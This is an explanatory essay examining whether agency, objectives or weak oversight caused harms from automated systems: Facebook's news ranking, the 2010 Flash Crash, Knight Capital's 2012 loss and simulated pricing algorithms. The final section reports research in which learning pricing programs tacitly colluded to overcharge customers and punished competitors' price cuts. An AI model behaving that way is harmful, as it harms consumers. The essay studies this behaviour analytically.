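Meta's treatment of news is the best-measured recent example. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post. The company then added more restrictions on news and politics, which it dropped in January 2025. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) tracked 40 American news organisations from January 2016 to 13 February 2025, using data on 5.2 million posts and 7.9 billion reactions.

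To make up for the missing control group, they also tracked 21 pages unrelated to news, such as those of restaurant chains and sports leagues. Between 2021 and 2024, reactions to news fell by about 78 percent while reactions to the other pages rose by about 78 percent. If people were losing interest in Facebook, reactions to both should have fallen. News organisations also posted more over this period, so a shortage of news can't explain the gap.

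The drop in reactions was especially large for low-quality outlets, which averaged the most reactions per post over the whole period, about 2,900 compared with 900 for high-quality outlets. After the reversal in January 2025, reactions to news rose again, most of all for low-quality outlets. Meta's decisions seem to have lowered and then raised the visibility of low-quality news, with its learning system in place throughout.

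The evidence for the fall is much better than the evidence for the return. The data stop a few weeks after the reversal, and reactions had already begun to recover around the November 2024 presidential election, when people had other reasons to react to news. Meta was also removing safeguards. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* (2025) reports that Meta shut off its US classifiers for spotting likely hoaxes, which by the company's own analyses could cut a hoax's reach by more than 90 percent. The increase in reactions to low-quality outlets could therefore come from the new ranking, the missing classifiers or political events. Reactions are also only a proxy for views, and they don't measure what readers came to believe.

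X has replaced more of its system than Meta has, but there is less evidence of the effects. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) records Elon Musk's announcement in May 2025 that a "lightweight version" of Grok, the language model made by his company xAI, would replace the recommendation algorithm. X published the new code in January 2026 and cut the weight of a reply in August. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* evaluates the new weights, but in its own reconstruction of the ranker and on posts from the older system, so its results can't show what happened on X itself. Even someone with the platform's records would have trouble measuring the effects, since Musk has promised updates every 24 to 48 hours.

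### Is the objective to blame?

Facebook's two cuts in 2020 left the learning system in place, so if the company's own data scientists are right about the results, the cuts suggest that the objective was a cause. The long decline of low-quality news after 2021 suggests the same. None of these sources measured hostility between the parties. They support a claim about which posts spread, and the objective clearly had a large effect on that.

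Facebook wanted conversations between friends and got attack posts in Poland, but the outcome was not a complete surprise. Before the change did any visible harm, an employee warned that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague agreed that this was possible. They could predict the kind of post that would gain, but not the particular posts. Someone who suspects agency can blame underspecification, since the engineers never chose the posts that won, but a designer who could list those posts in advance would not need a learning system.

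The ranker learned which posts draw comments, but Peretti's staff and the party's social media team worked out for themselves what to write. A program that counted comments and multiplied by 30 would have rewarded them in much the same way. A fixed formula also moved readers towards extreme articles on D'Ignazi and colleagues' small news site. The learning system added prediction, which let Facebook promote a provocative post before anyone had replied to it. Facebook could have measured the effect of prediction by keeping the 30 points and replacing the predictions with a count of comments already made.

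## What caused the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010?

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell to about 9 percent below its previous close, and more than half of that fall happened in roughly seven minutes. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated for almost five months and published *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* on 30 September 2010. They concluded that a fund's program had sold futures very quickly into a nervous market with few buyers, and that other firms' programs then deepened the fall and spread it. Most later disagreement is about why a large sale turned into a crash.

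### From 2:32 to 3:08

The seller, which news reports later identified as the fund company Waddell & Reed, owned shares and wanted protection in case they lost value. It decided to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, which are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. If the market fell, the fund would lose money on its shares but gain on the futures. Each contract was worth about $55,000, so the order came to about $4.1 billion.

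The fund used an execution algorithm that aimed each minute to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes much of the staff's chronology, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* relays the details of the fastest trading.

| New York time | What happened |
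|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program began selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini fell about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, 49 percent of all volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold |
| 2:45:28 | Standing offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day, and the exchange paused trading for five seconds |
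| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed, and the E-mini soon began to recover |
| 3:08 | The E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop |

Prices were already falling before 2:32 because of bad news about Greek government debt. According to slides the SEC and CFTC (2010) presented that May, the S&P 500 was down 1.8 percent at 2:00, 4.4 percent at 2:40 and 8.6 percent at its lowest, between 2:45 and 2:47.

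The fall spread to shares partly through arbitrageurs, who profit when two prices that should match drift apart. When E-mini futures became cheap relative to the shares in the index, arbitrageurs bought the futures and sold the shares, or a fund that holds them. This added demand for the futures but pushed share prices down too.

Many individual shares kept falling after the futures began to recover. Automatic checks had paused the systems of many high-frequency traders, and some of those firms stopped trading. The falling prices set off stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if a price drops to a chosen level. Some of these orders could be filled only at placeholder prices that market makers had never expected anyone to accept. Accenture, a large consulting company, briefly traded at one cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices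 at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

### How trading volume sped up the selling

The fund's program tied its selling to volume, and its own selling could raise volume. Suppose traders exchange 100,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 9,000 in the next. High-frequency traders buy them and resell them to one another, and volume doubles to 200,000. The program then sells 18,000, even though no additional buyers want to keep the contracts.

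How far this goes depends on how often the contracts change hands. Suppose other people trade 50,000 contracts every minute regardless, and each contract the program sells changes hands m times within the minute, counting the program's own sale. Then:

sales this minute = 0.09 × (50,000 + m × sales last minute)

The program sells 4,500 contracts in the first minute. The table shows what follows if it keeps going until it has sold all 75,000.

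| Times each contract changes hands (m) | Sales in the fifth minute | Minute in which the order is complete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,945 | 16th |
| 5 | 8,031 | 10th |
| 10 | 18,428 | 6th |

If each contract changes hands more than about 11 times, sales rise by a larger amount each minute. If it changes hands fewer times, sales level off. Resales alone could therefore make a steady program sell very fast without anyone changing its rule.

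CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, gives five-minute volume totals in *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010). Average volume rose from about 14,800 contracts a minute between 2:30 and 2:35 to 49,500 between 2:40 and 2:45, which would have raised the program's target from about 1,330 contracts a minute to 4,460. The totals don't show how much of the extra volume came from high-frequency traders reselling the fund's contracts, since other frightened sellers also add to volume.

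Trading volume served as a proxy for liquidity. On most days heavy trading means many people are willing to buy, so selling a fixed share of volume keeps an order small compared with what the market can absorb. On 6 May volume rose while the number of contracts people were offering to buy fell.

### Did high-frequency traders cause the crash?

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which showed the account on each side and covered more than 15,000 accounts. They defined high-frequency traders as the 16 most active accounts among those that bought and sold all day while holding few contracts. They found that the second-by-second relationship between changes in these accounts' holdings and changes in prices was about the same during the crash as on the three days before it.

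The same records show why these firms couldn't have absorbed the sale. Over the four days, the high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. As prices fell, investors who were building up positions for the day sold 33,944 more contracts than similar investors bought. The fund's program sold about 35,000 in almost the same period. Without the program, such investors would have bought and sold nearly equal numbers of contracts if everyone else had traded as they did. This is good evidence for the staff's view that the sale mattered, although others would probably have traded differently without it.

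Kirilenko and colleagues say their comparison does not show causation, because prices and holdings affect each other. An unchanged strategy can also do more damage in a market that has changed. On the three ordinary days, high-frequency traders made about 34 percent of the sales that accepted a standing offer to buy, but 55 percent of the last 100 such sales before the price dropped a step. They sold quickly to the last buyers at each price, so slower sellers had to accept the next price down.

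In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues argued that this habit speeds up price changes by only a few milliseconds in a calm market, but makes a fall worse when one side is doing most of the selling. They concluded that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". Hammond, Chan and colleagues cite findings of this kind. The abstract of the 2017 version omits the quoted statement and reports only that the firms' trading pattern did not change.

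One episode fits the stronger wording. Shortly before the five-second pause, high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had accumulated, and prices fell significantly further. That was far fewer than the fund's 35,000, but about twice as many as buyers were still offering to take when trading paused. The slower market makers kept the contracts they had bought until after the pause.

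The official report and this research do not independently confirm each other, because the staff based part of their account of the futures market on an early draft of the paper, and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. Other researchers have had trouble checking the details because the CFTC cut off academic access to the data after the first results came out. Kirilenko and colleagues write that this also prevented them from measuring how much the fast firms' trading cost the market makers.

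### Was the selling program as aggressive as it sounds?

A program can sell by accepting a standing offer to buy, which may push the price down at once, or by posting its own offer to sell and waiting for a buyer. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the fund's program only posted offers and waited. If so, the usual account, in which the program kept accepting standing offers to buy in the order book, is wrong.

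Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the program's trades and found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best price available. This contradicts Nanex's claim. But the other half were limit orders, which set a minimum price and may wait, so the program's method for placing each order was less crude than its method for deciding how many to place.

After the staff published their report, CME defended the seller, saying its order was a genuine hedge and a modest part of the day's trading. CME's own five-minute totals support the point about size, since the fund's 35,000 contracts were about 7 percent of the roughly 483,000 traded between 2:30 and 2:45. But volume counts every resale, so 7 percent of volume can be most of the selling that isn't reversed within seconds. By that measure the fund's sale was enormous, about equal to the 33,944 contracts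 that had no matching long-term buyer.

A better argument for the seller is that its program sold the other 40,000 contracts after 2:45, under the same rule, while prices were rising. The rule alone therefore wasn't enough to make prices fall. It made them fall when too few people were willing to buy.

### Too many links between markets, or too few?

Menkveld and Yueshen blame a different mechanism in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019). They offer what they call suggestive evidence that the links between markets broke. The E-mini and SPY, an exchange-traded fund, both follow the S&P 500, so arbitrageurs normally keep their prices together.

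Suppose the E-mini and SPY are both worth $100 and a large seller pushes the E-mini to $99. An arbitrageur buys the E-mini at $99, sells SPY at $100 and keeps the difference, so the seller indirectly sells to people who buy SPY. If the arbitrageurs withdraw, the seller has to find all its buyers in the futures market, and the E-mini might drop to $95 before enough of them appear. Menkveld and Yueshen found that such a break in arbitrage can be extremely expensive for a large seller, so the fund was itself harmed by the crash that its sale set off.

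This seems to clash with the official account, in which arbitrageurs spread the fall from futures to shares. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, also wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that the connections between markets made the problem worse. Both accounts can be true at different moments. A sale lowers many prices slightly while the links between markets hold, but lowers one price a lot when they break. This does not mean that regulators could have prevented the crash simply by separating the markets.

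*Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen's summary for general readers in INSEAD Knowledge, compares a flash crash to an earthquake, in which mild waves arrive seconds before the destructive ones. It recommends watching arbitrage between markets more closely than anyone does now.

CME Group also pointed to poor coordination, but blamed the stock exchanges. Four days after the crash, it described trading in its own futures as orderly and noted that it had cancelled no futures trades. It found no sign that algorithms in its markets had caused the fall. When trading in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture became disorderly, the New York Stock Exchange slowed it down. Orders then went to other exchanges, which had different rules and possibly fewer buyers, and prices there kept falling.

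This is a plausible explanation for the penny trades, which happened after the futures had begun to recover. It explains much less about the first part of the crash. In CME's own account, the futures fell before the shares did, and CME had an obvious interest in placing the blame elsewhere. CME also wrote its account before the staff had traced the fund's order.

### Warning signs in the order flow

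David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara looked for signs of trouble earlier in the day. Market makers lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do, and a one-sided stream of orders, which Easley and his co-authors call "toxic", can be a sign that this is happening. Market makers who suspect this may offer to trade fewer contracts or leave the market.

VPIN, a measure of toxicity developed by Easley and his co-authors, divides trading into blocks of equal volume, estimates how unbalanced buying and selling were in each, and averages the results over recent blocks. In a block of 1,000 contracts, the imbalance is zero if buyers and sellers each initiated 500. If sellers initiated 800 and buyers 200, it is 600 out of 1,000, or 0.6. In a 2011 paper, Easley's team reported abnormally high toxicity in the hours before the crash.

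That would explain why so few buyers remained when the fund started selling, and it makes the sale look more like a trigger than the whole cause. But Easley and his co-authors applied the measure to 6 May after they knew what had happened. To judge whether it works as a warning, regulators would also need to know how often it reaches such levels on days when nothing goes wrong.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

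In April 2015, the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader who worked from his parents' house in west London, with 22 criminal counts, including fraud and market manipulation. Prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before anyone can accept them.

The order book in the first section shows how spoofing works. Buyers want 2,000 shares in total and sellers offer 1,000. If a spoofer adds offers to sell 4,000 shares slightly above the current price, the market suddenly seems full of sellers. Some buyers lower their bids, and the spoofer, who sold a few shares earlier, buys them back more cheaply and cancels the offers to sell 4,000. Sarao had modified commercial software to place and cancel such orders automatically. On the day of the crash he placed about $200 million of sell orders, which his program changed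 or replaced 19,000 times before he cancelled them.

The CFTC concluded that the trader Navinder Sarao "was at least significantly responsible for the order imbalances" that came before the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud. His plea established that he had manipulated the market, but not how much he had contributed to the crash.

The evidence suggests that Sarao made a minor contribution to the crash rather than causing it alone. He had begun spoofing in 2009, so he must have done it on many days when there was no crash. His orders that day were worth about 5 percent of the fund's, and the fund's program actually sold its contracts. The journalist John Bates compared blaming Sarao to blaming lightning for starting a fire. Still, Sarao's false offers to sell could have done more harm than usual that afternoon because buyers were already leaving the market.

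Sarao's case is also a poor example of an algorithm acting on its own, because his program did what he had designed it to do, which was to deceive people.

### Agency, objective or oversight?

The fund's program had very little agency, and that little hardly affected its trades. A clerk who read the last minute's volume, multiplied it by 0.09 and sold that many contracts would have sold nearly the same amounts at nearly the same times.

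The fund's program caused trouble partly because it was too rigid. A program with somewhat more agency might have done less harm, because it could have adapted to falling prices and slowed down when buyers became scarce. Trade journalist Rob Daly makes a related criticism in *The Telltale Trade*, questioning whether it was wise to push through such a large order with a "fire-and-forget algorithm". More freedom could also have led to worse behaviour, such as racing to sell before others did, so this doesn't show that agency is safe.

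Changing the program's objective would probably have helped a great deal. Traders had exchanged about 2.4 million E-minis on each of the three previous days, so the fund's 75,000 contracts were roughly 3 percent of a normal day's volume. The fund could have spread the sale over the day or told the program to stop below a certain price. The CFTC and SEC staff noted that the fund had sold at least as many contracts in one day once before, using some manual trading and several algorithms based on price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts in that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell. People were more involved that time and the market was presumably calmer, but the fund did have a slower method available.

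It is harder to tell whether the high-frequency traders' use of programs with more agency than the fund's made the crash worse. Each firm had good reason to avoid holding many contracts as prices fell, but could do so only by selling them. When all the firms did this at once, they mostly traded the contracts back and forth among themselves. Programs following simple fixed rules might have produced the same result, as the two selling programs did in the earlier order-book example. To find out whether agency mattered, researchers would have to simulate the crash with the high-frequency traders removed or their programs simplified.

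Some oversight was well designed, but some was missing. CME limited each E-mini order to 2,000 contracts to catch typing errors, but the limit couldn't stop a program that split 75,000 contracts into many small orders. Trading across the whole market would halt only if the Dow fell at least 10 percent, and it had fallen about 9 percent. Individual exchanges had different rules for slowing trading.

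The safeguard that worked was also automatic. CME's system paused trading when a series of stop orders was about to push the price more than six index points from its recent level. For five seconds people could add, change or cancel orders, but nothing traded. The E-mini's price did not fall any lower that day.

The pause changed the oversight but left the fund's program and its rule in place, so it is the nearest thing to an experiment in the episode. Kirilenko and colleagues recommended more such pauses in 2014, arguing that they make traders supply liquidity together instead of rushing to trade first. However, by 2:45 prices had also fallen far enough to attract bargain hunters, who might have stopped the fall without the pause, and nobody can separate the two effects from a single case.

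### One seller or the whole market?

Daly thinks someone made a badly timed trade without knowing how few buyers there were. He thinks it could have happened to anyone and that the problem was not systemic. Chilton wrote that "there was no one culprit". People in the industry were divided, and Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official explanation hadn't convinced everyone.

Daly is right about the trigger. The program's sales nearly matched the shortfall in buyers, so the futures probably would not have crashed at 2:45 without the fund. But his own description undermines the larger claim. If an ordinary mistake by anyone can lower some share prices by about a cent and wipe out nearly all the value of others, the market system itself is fragile.

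The size of the crash therefore resulted from the interaction between the fund's rule, the fast firms' resales, the arbitrage and the automatic checks that removed buyers. Responsibility falls more on the fund, which chose a rule with no minimum price, and on the exchanges and regulators, which chose the safeguards.

### How lasting was the harm?

The E-mini fell 5.1 percent in 13 minutes and rose 6.4 percent in the next 23. An investor who checked their shares that morning and evening would have seen a bad day but not a disaster. The permanent losses fell mainly on people who sold in between. The exchanges cancelled only trades that were at least 60 percent off, so someone who sold a $10 share for $3.90 got it back, but someone who sold for $4.50 did not. Much of what the sellers lost went to the buyers.

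The crash also made some people trust markets less. In a June 2010 survey cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, over 80 percent of US financial advisers to ordinary investors said that overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading was the main contributor to the volatility on 6 May. But the survey only measures the advisers' beliefs, which many of them had probably learned from the news. Kirilenko and colleagues think such events shake some people's confidence for a while but probably have little effect on how well markets distribute money and risk.

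## What caused Knight Capital's loss of 1 August 2012?

Knight Capital, which handled about 10 percent of all trading in US shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because one of its servers ran old code that kept trading after it had filled customers' orders. A technician had failed to update that server, and no automatic limit stopped the trading. The main public account is the SEC's order penalising the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (16 October 2013).

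### How an unused function came back

The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that received "parent" orders from other parts of the firm and sent "child" orders to exchanges to fill them. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers.

Power Peg had used a counter to add up the shares traded and stop the child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. The move disabled the counter in Power Peg, but Knight didn't notice because it did not retest the old function.

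In July 2012 Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start handling small investors' orders on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched on older code called Power Peg. This was safe only if the new code replaced Power Peg on every server. Knight's staff installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No colleague checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

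On 1 August the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag switched on Power Peg. Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares.

### One order in the faulty loop

Suppose a customer wants to buy 100 shares of the company whose order book appears in the first section. Sellers offer 200 shares at $10.02, 300 at $10.03 and 500 at $10.05. A working router buys 100 shares for $1,002, counts them and stops. Power Peg buys the same 100 shares, but its count stays at zero, so it sends another order for 100.

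| Purchase | Price | Shares bought so far | Shares counted | Shares apparently still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $10.02 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2nd | $10.02 | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| 3rd | $10.03 | 300 | 0 | 100 |
| 10th | $10.05 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |

After ten purchases, no shares are left on offer, and Knight has paid $9,036 for 900 shares that no customer ordered. If it sells them to the buyers in the same order book, it gets $8,977 and loses $59, because its buying raised the price it paid and its selling lowers the price it receives.

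The real trades also averaged about 100 shares each, but each customer order set off nearly 19,000 of them on average, or about seven a second. By the time the router stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 other companies, and would have to buy them back. The final loss was about 7 percent of the combined value of these positions.

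### Missed chances to stop it

At about 8:01 a.m. the router began processing other orders, meant for early trading. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff the first warnings, in 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls these emails alerts, but the SEC found that Knight had not designed them as alerts and that staff generally didn't read them. The wording might even have reassured someone who did read one, because it said Power Peg was disabled.

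Once trading began, the excess shares collected in an account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to an unfilled order. The 900 extra shares in the example would have gone there. Part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but this information never reached the router.

The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic stop was linked to it. Knight built up unwanted positions at an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so a linked stop could have ended the trading almost at once. Knight also capped the prices it would accept, but the cap didn't cover orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, and all 212 orders were of this kind.

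Senior staff saw the account growing when the market opened. Their monitoring program sent no alerts, so people had to watch it. It did not display the limits, which viewers had to know already, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. According to INSEAD Knowledge, officials on the exchange's trading floor also noticed the unusual trades and warned Knight that it was the source.

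Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the problem while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends automated rollback, an automatic return to the previous version of a program. Knight's loss is a reason to doubt that recommendation, because the previous version was dangerous and rolling back faster would have spread the fault faster. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders whichever version was at fault.

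Knight also had a smaller failure in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to set prices on Monday morning. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

### Who bore the cost?

Knight's trades moved market prices, so some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones. The SEC found that in 75 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than 20 percent of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5 percent. In 37 of those stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10 percent.

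Collin-Dufresne, Bogousslavsky and Saglam (2021) found in *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs* that stocks Knight bought heavily rose by about 4 percent during the failure, and those it sold heavily fell by about as much. Prices and the gap between buying and selling prices took a day to return to normal, but large investors' trading costs stayed higher for more than a week. These extra costs were a diffuse harm, since an investor who paid slightly more days later was unlikely to blame Knight.

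However, most of the known damage fell on Knight and its shareholders, so it was not the diffuse, hard-to-trace kind that critics link to agency. The firm merged with a competitor, Getco, the next year.

### How far can we rely on the SEC's order?

The SEC charged Knight with breaking the market access rule, which requires firms that trade directly on exchanges to have controls that limit the risks. The SEC (2013) called this its first enforcement action under the rule, adopted in 2010. It also found that Knight had broken rules on short sales, which are sales of shares the seller does not own. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3 percent of its trading loss, and agreed to hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings.

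The SEC's order enforces a rule on controls, so it naturally describes failures of control. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013), the engineer John Allspaw objects to treating the order as an explanation. The SEC compared what Knight did with what the rule required, and Allspaw argues that this comparison can't explain why the staff's actions made sense to them at the time. For instance, it doesn't show why the technician believed all eight servers had the new code, or whether staff had received similar emails before and learned to ignore them. He also points out that returning to the last working version is a normal response to trouble after an update.

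Allspaw suspects that hindsight influenced the SEC's judgement that Knight's controls were not "reasonably designed", since the same controls would presumably have been judged reasonable the day before the loss. Rule 15c3-5 left room for interpretation. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule, so other firms had to learn from Knight's case what the regulator expected.

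In a comment under Kitchen Soap's post, Richard Cook writes that accident investigators tend to list only causes that people can change, which is why aircraft accident reports don't list gravity as a cause. A regulator that accepts automated trading as a normal part of the market is similarly unlikely to name automation as the cause of a loss. But the SEC did write that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event.

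The charge of hindsight is only partly convincing. Another reader replied to Allspaw that, well before the accident, the SEC had demanded limits at the point where orders leave for the market. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code, and one trading group had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their limits on profit and loss. So the firm knew about such safeguards but had not applied them to this router. Even so, the SEC's order is better evidence that oversight was weak than that no other cause mattered.

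### Did agency cause the loss?

Knight's order router, like the typical one rated earlier, had little agency apart from acting without approval. It had no learned goal and no plan. Power Peg was even less goal-directed without its counter, because it couldn't register that it had filled an order. Chan and colleagues exclude bugs, so Knight's loss isn't an example of the harm they describe.

A badly chosen objective doesn't explain the loss either. Knight wanted the router to fill customers' orders, and the count of filled shares was a good measure of that until the programmers disconnected it.

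Weak oversight passes the test from the third section, since the loss would have been far smaller if someone had checked the eighth server or set trading to stop at the account's limit. Weak oversight passes that test in nearly every case, but it explains this loss much better than it explains most others, because the missing checks were ordinary ones that Knight used elsewhere.

The argument for blaming agency anyway is that the router had a direct impact, sending millions of orders at high speed without a person approving any of them. If Knight had instead given each of the 212 orders to a clerk with the same faulty instruction, and each clerk had bought or sold 100 shares every ten seconds, they would have traded about 5.7 million shares in 45 minutes, less than 2 percent of what the router traded. Most of them would also have questioned the instruction long before then. The router also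 changed prices for the rest of the market, so it can't be dismissed as a factory robot.

A review by AI and Faith quotes Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons, who sees Knight as a warning about "using an autonomous system in a high-stakes application", especially if people can't intervene. Knight's engineers could intervene, and they removed code from seven servers while the router was running, but they didn't know what was wrong and nobody had told them when to disconnect it. They had 45 minutes, so INSEAD Knowledge's argument that the systems were so fast that people had little time to stop them is true only of the first few seconds. If the losses had grown evenly, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million.

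*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) tries to separate the faulty update from the automation with a formula:

loss = chance of a fault × level of automation × largest possible loss

The paper puts the loss at $440 million, the level of automation at 0.9 and the largest possible loss at $500 million. From these figures it calculates a 98 percent chance of a fault each time Knight installed new code. It concludes that the faulty update was the dominant factor, but that automation made harm nearly certain once the fault occurred. The second conclusion is reasonable, but the calculation supports neither, because it treats the loss from one disaster as the average loss over many updates. If the largest possible loss had been $1 billion, the same formula would give a chance of 49 percent.

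Knight's own servers provide a better comparison. On the morning of 1 August all eight sent orders without approval, but only the one with the old code ran out of control. When engineers removed the new code from the other seven, those servers began to run Power Peg too. Directness of impact explains how a small mistake became so expensive, but it was the same on all eight servers before and after the change, so it can't explain why only one server failed at first or why the failure spread.

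Software errors like this one are therefore only weakly linked to agency. The more directly a system acts, without waiting for approval, the more damage a bug can do before anyone notices. But if speed and the lack of approval were enough to link a harm to agency, a payroll program that paid everyone twice would also count, and the argument would be about automation in general.

Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, also treat the loss as a problem of automation. Drawing on 189 interviews with people in the markets, they argue that automated markets are tightly coupled, meaning that each part's output feeds into the next so directly that people have little time to step in. They think trading firms could avoid collapses like Knight's by changing how they are run, adopting the habits of organisations that do dangerous work reliably,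 such as aircraft carriers, where crews look for small errors and report them before they grow.

The loss may even illustrate the danger of too little agency. *Developer Operations and Engineering Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) suggests that one root cause was the program's "single-mindedness", since it kept issuing orders without reassessing whether they served the trading system's overall objectives. A program that could reassess this would be more goal-directed and might have stopped by itself. But Knight didn't need such a program, because a fixed rule that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have caught the error. The SEC gave such a comparison as an example of the controls that Knight lacked.

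## Do algorithms that learn harm markets in ways that fixed rules do not?

In simulations, programs that learn to set prices by trial and error often end up overcharging customers without being told to. Fixed rules can also raise prices, and in simulated markets they are enough to cause a crash. These studies come closer than the earlier cases to varying agency while holding the objective fixed, because nearly every program in them pursues profit.

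### Why two competitors might not cut prices

Suppose two petrol stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at €1.80. Each litre costs them €1.60, so each earns €200 a day. If one cuts its price to €1.75 and attracts every customer, it earns 2,000 × €0.15 = €300 that day. If the other station matches the cut the next day, each earns only €150.

The first station gains €100 on the first day, then loses €50 a day while the low price lasts, so the cut loses money if those losses continue for more than two days. If both owners understand this, they may leave their prices at €1.80 without discussing it, which economists call tacit collusion. Competition law typically targets explicit agreements, so it usually doesn't cover tacit collusion.

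An owner who considers only today's profit would cut the price. Tacit collusion of this kind therefore depends on long-term planning, one of the four characteristics of agency, and on remembering what the competitor did.

### How pricing programs learned to collude

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two firms that sell similar products and repeatedly set prices at the same time. Each firm used a Q-learning program, the same method as the simulated news recommender that polarized its readers. The program chose among 15 prices and stored only the last price each firm had set. It kept a table of Q, the estimated total profit from charging a given price after a given pair of last prices. There were 15 × 15 = 225 such pairs and 15 prices to choose from after each, so the table had 3,375 cells.

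After each period, the program updates one cell:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit now + δ × best Q in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets, and δ is the discount factor, written γ earlier. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the old estimate is 5. The program earns 0.3, and the best estimate in the situation it reaches next is 6. The new estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 6) = 5.15. A price cut raises profit now, but if the competitor also cuts in response, the next situation is worth less. After enough experience, the estimate for cutting falls below the estimate for keeping the price high.

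The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually switched to the price with the highest estimate. They did not communicate, and they knew nothing about the market beforehand. Each product cost 1 to make. Competing firms would have charged about 1.47, and firms acting as a monopoly about 1.9. Calvano and colleagues measured where the programs ended up between these two outcomes:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

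If a firm would earn 100 under competition and 150 under monopoly, earning 142.50 is a profit gain of 85 percent. Across the learning settings the researchers tried, the average profit gain was 70 to 90 percent.

To find out why prices stayed high, they forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its own price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54. Both then raised their prices again, and the punishment usually ended within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's long-run profit by 3 to 4 percent on average, and more than 95 percent of such cuts were unprofitable.

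The table shows how the profit gain changed when the researchers altered one feature of their main experiment.

| Version | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two firms, discount factor of 0.95 | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| A competitor that enters and leaves at random | Under 60% |
| Discount factor of 0.35 | 16% |

The last row is the most useful for the argument about agency. The programs still learned, set prices without approval and pursued profit, but they planned less far ahead, and most of the collusion disappeared. The 16 percent probably overstates the remaining collusion, because the coarse list of 15 prices can by itself produce a gain of about 12 percent. Collusion also nearly disappeared when the programs could not remember past prices.

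The test does not perfectly isolate planning, because a lower discount factor also shifts the objective from profit over time towards immediate profit. It changes how quickly the program learns too, which may be why the profit gain rose slightly when the researchers lowered the factor still further. Even so, the test is good evidence that planning, combined with memory, caused the high prices in this simulation.

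### Would this happen in a real market?

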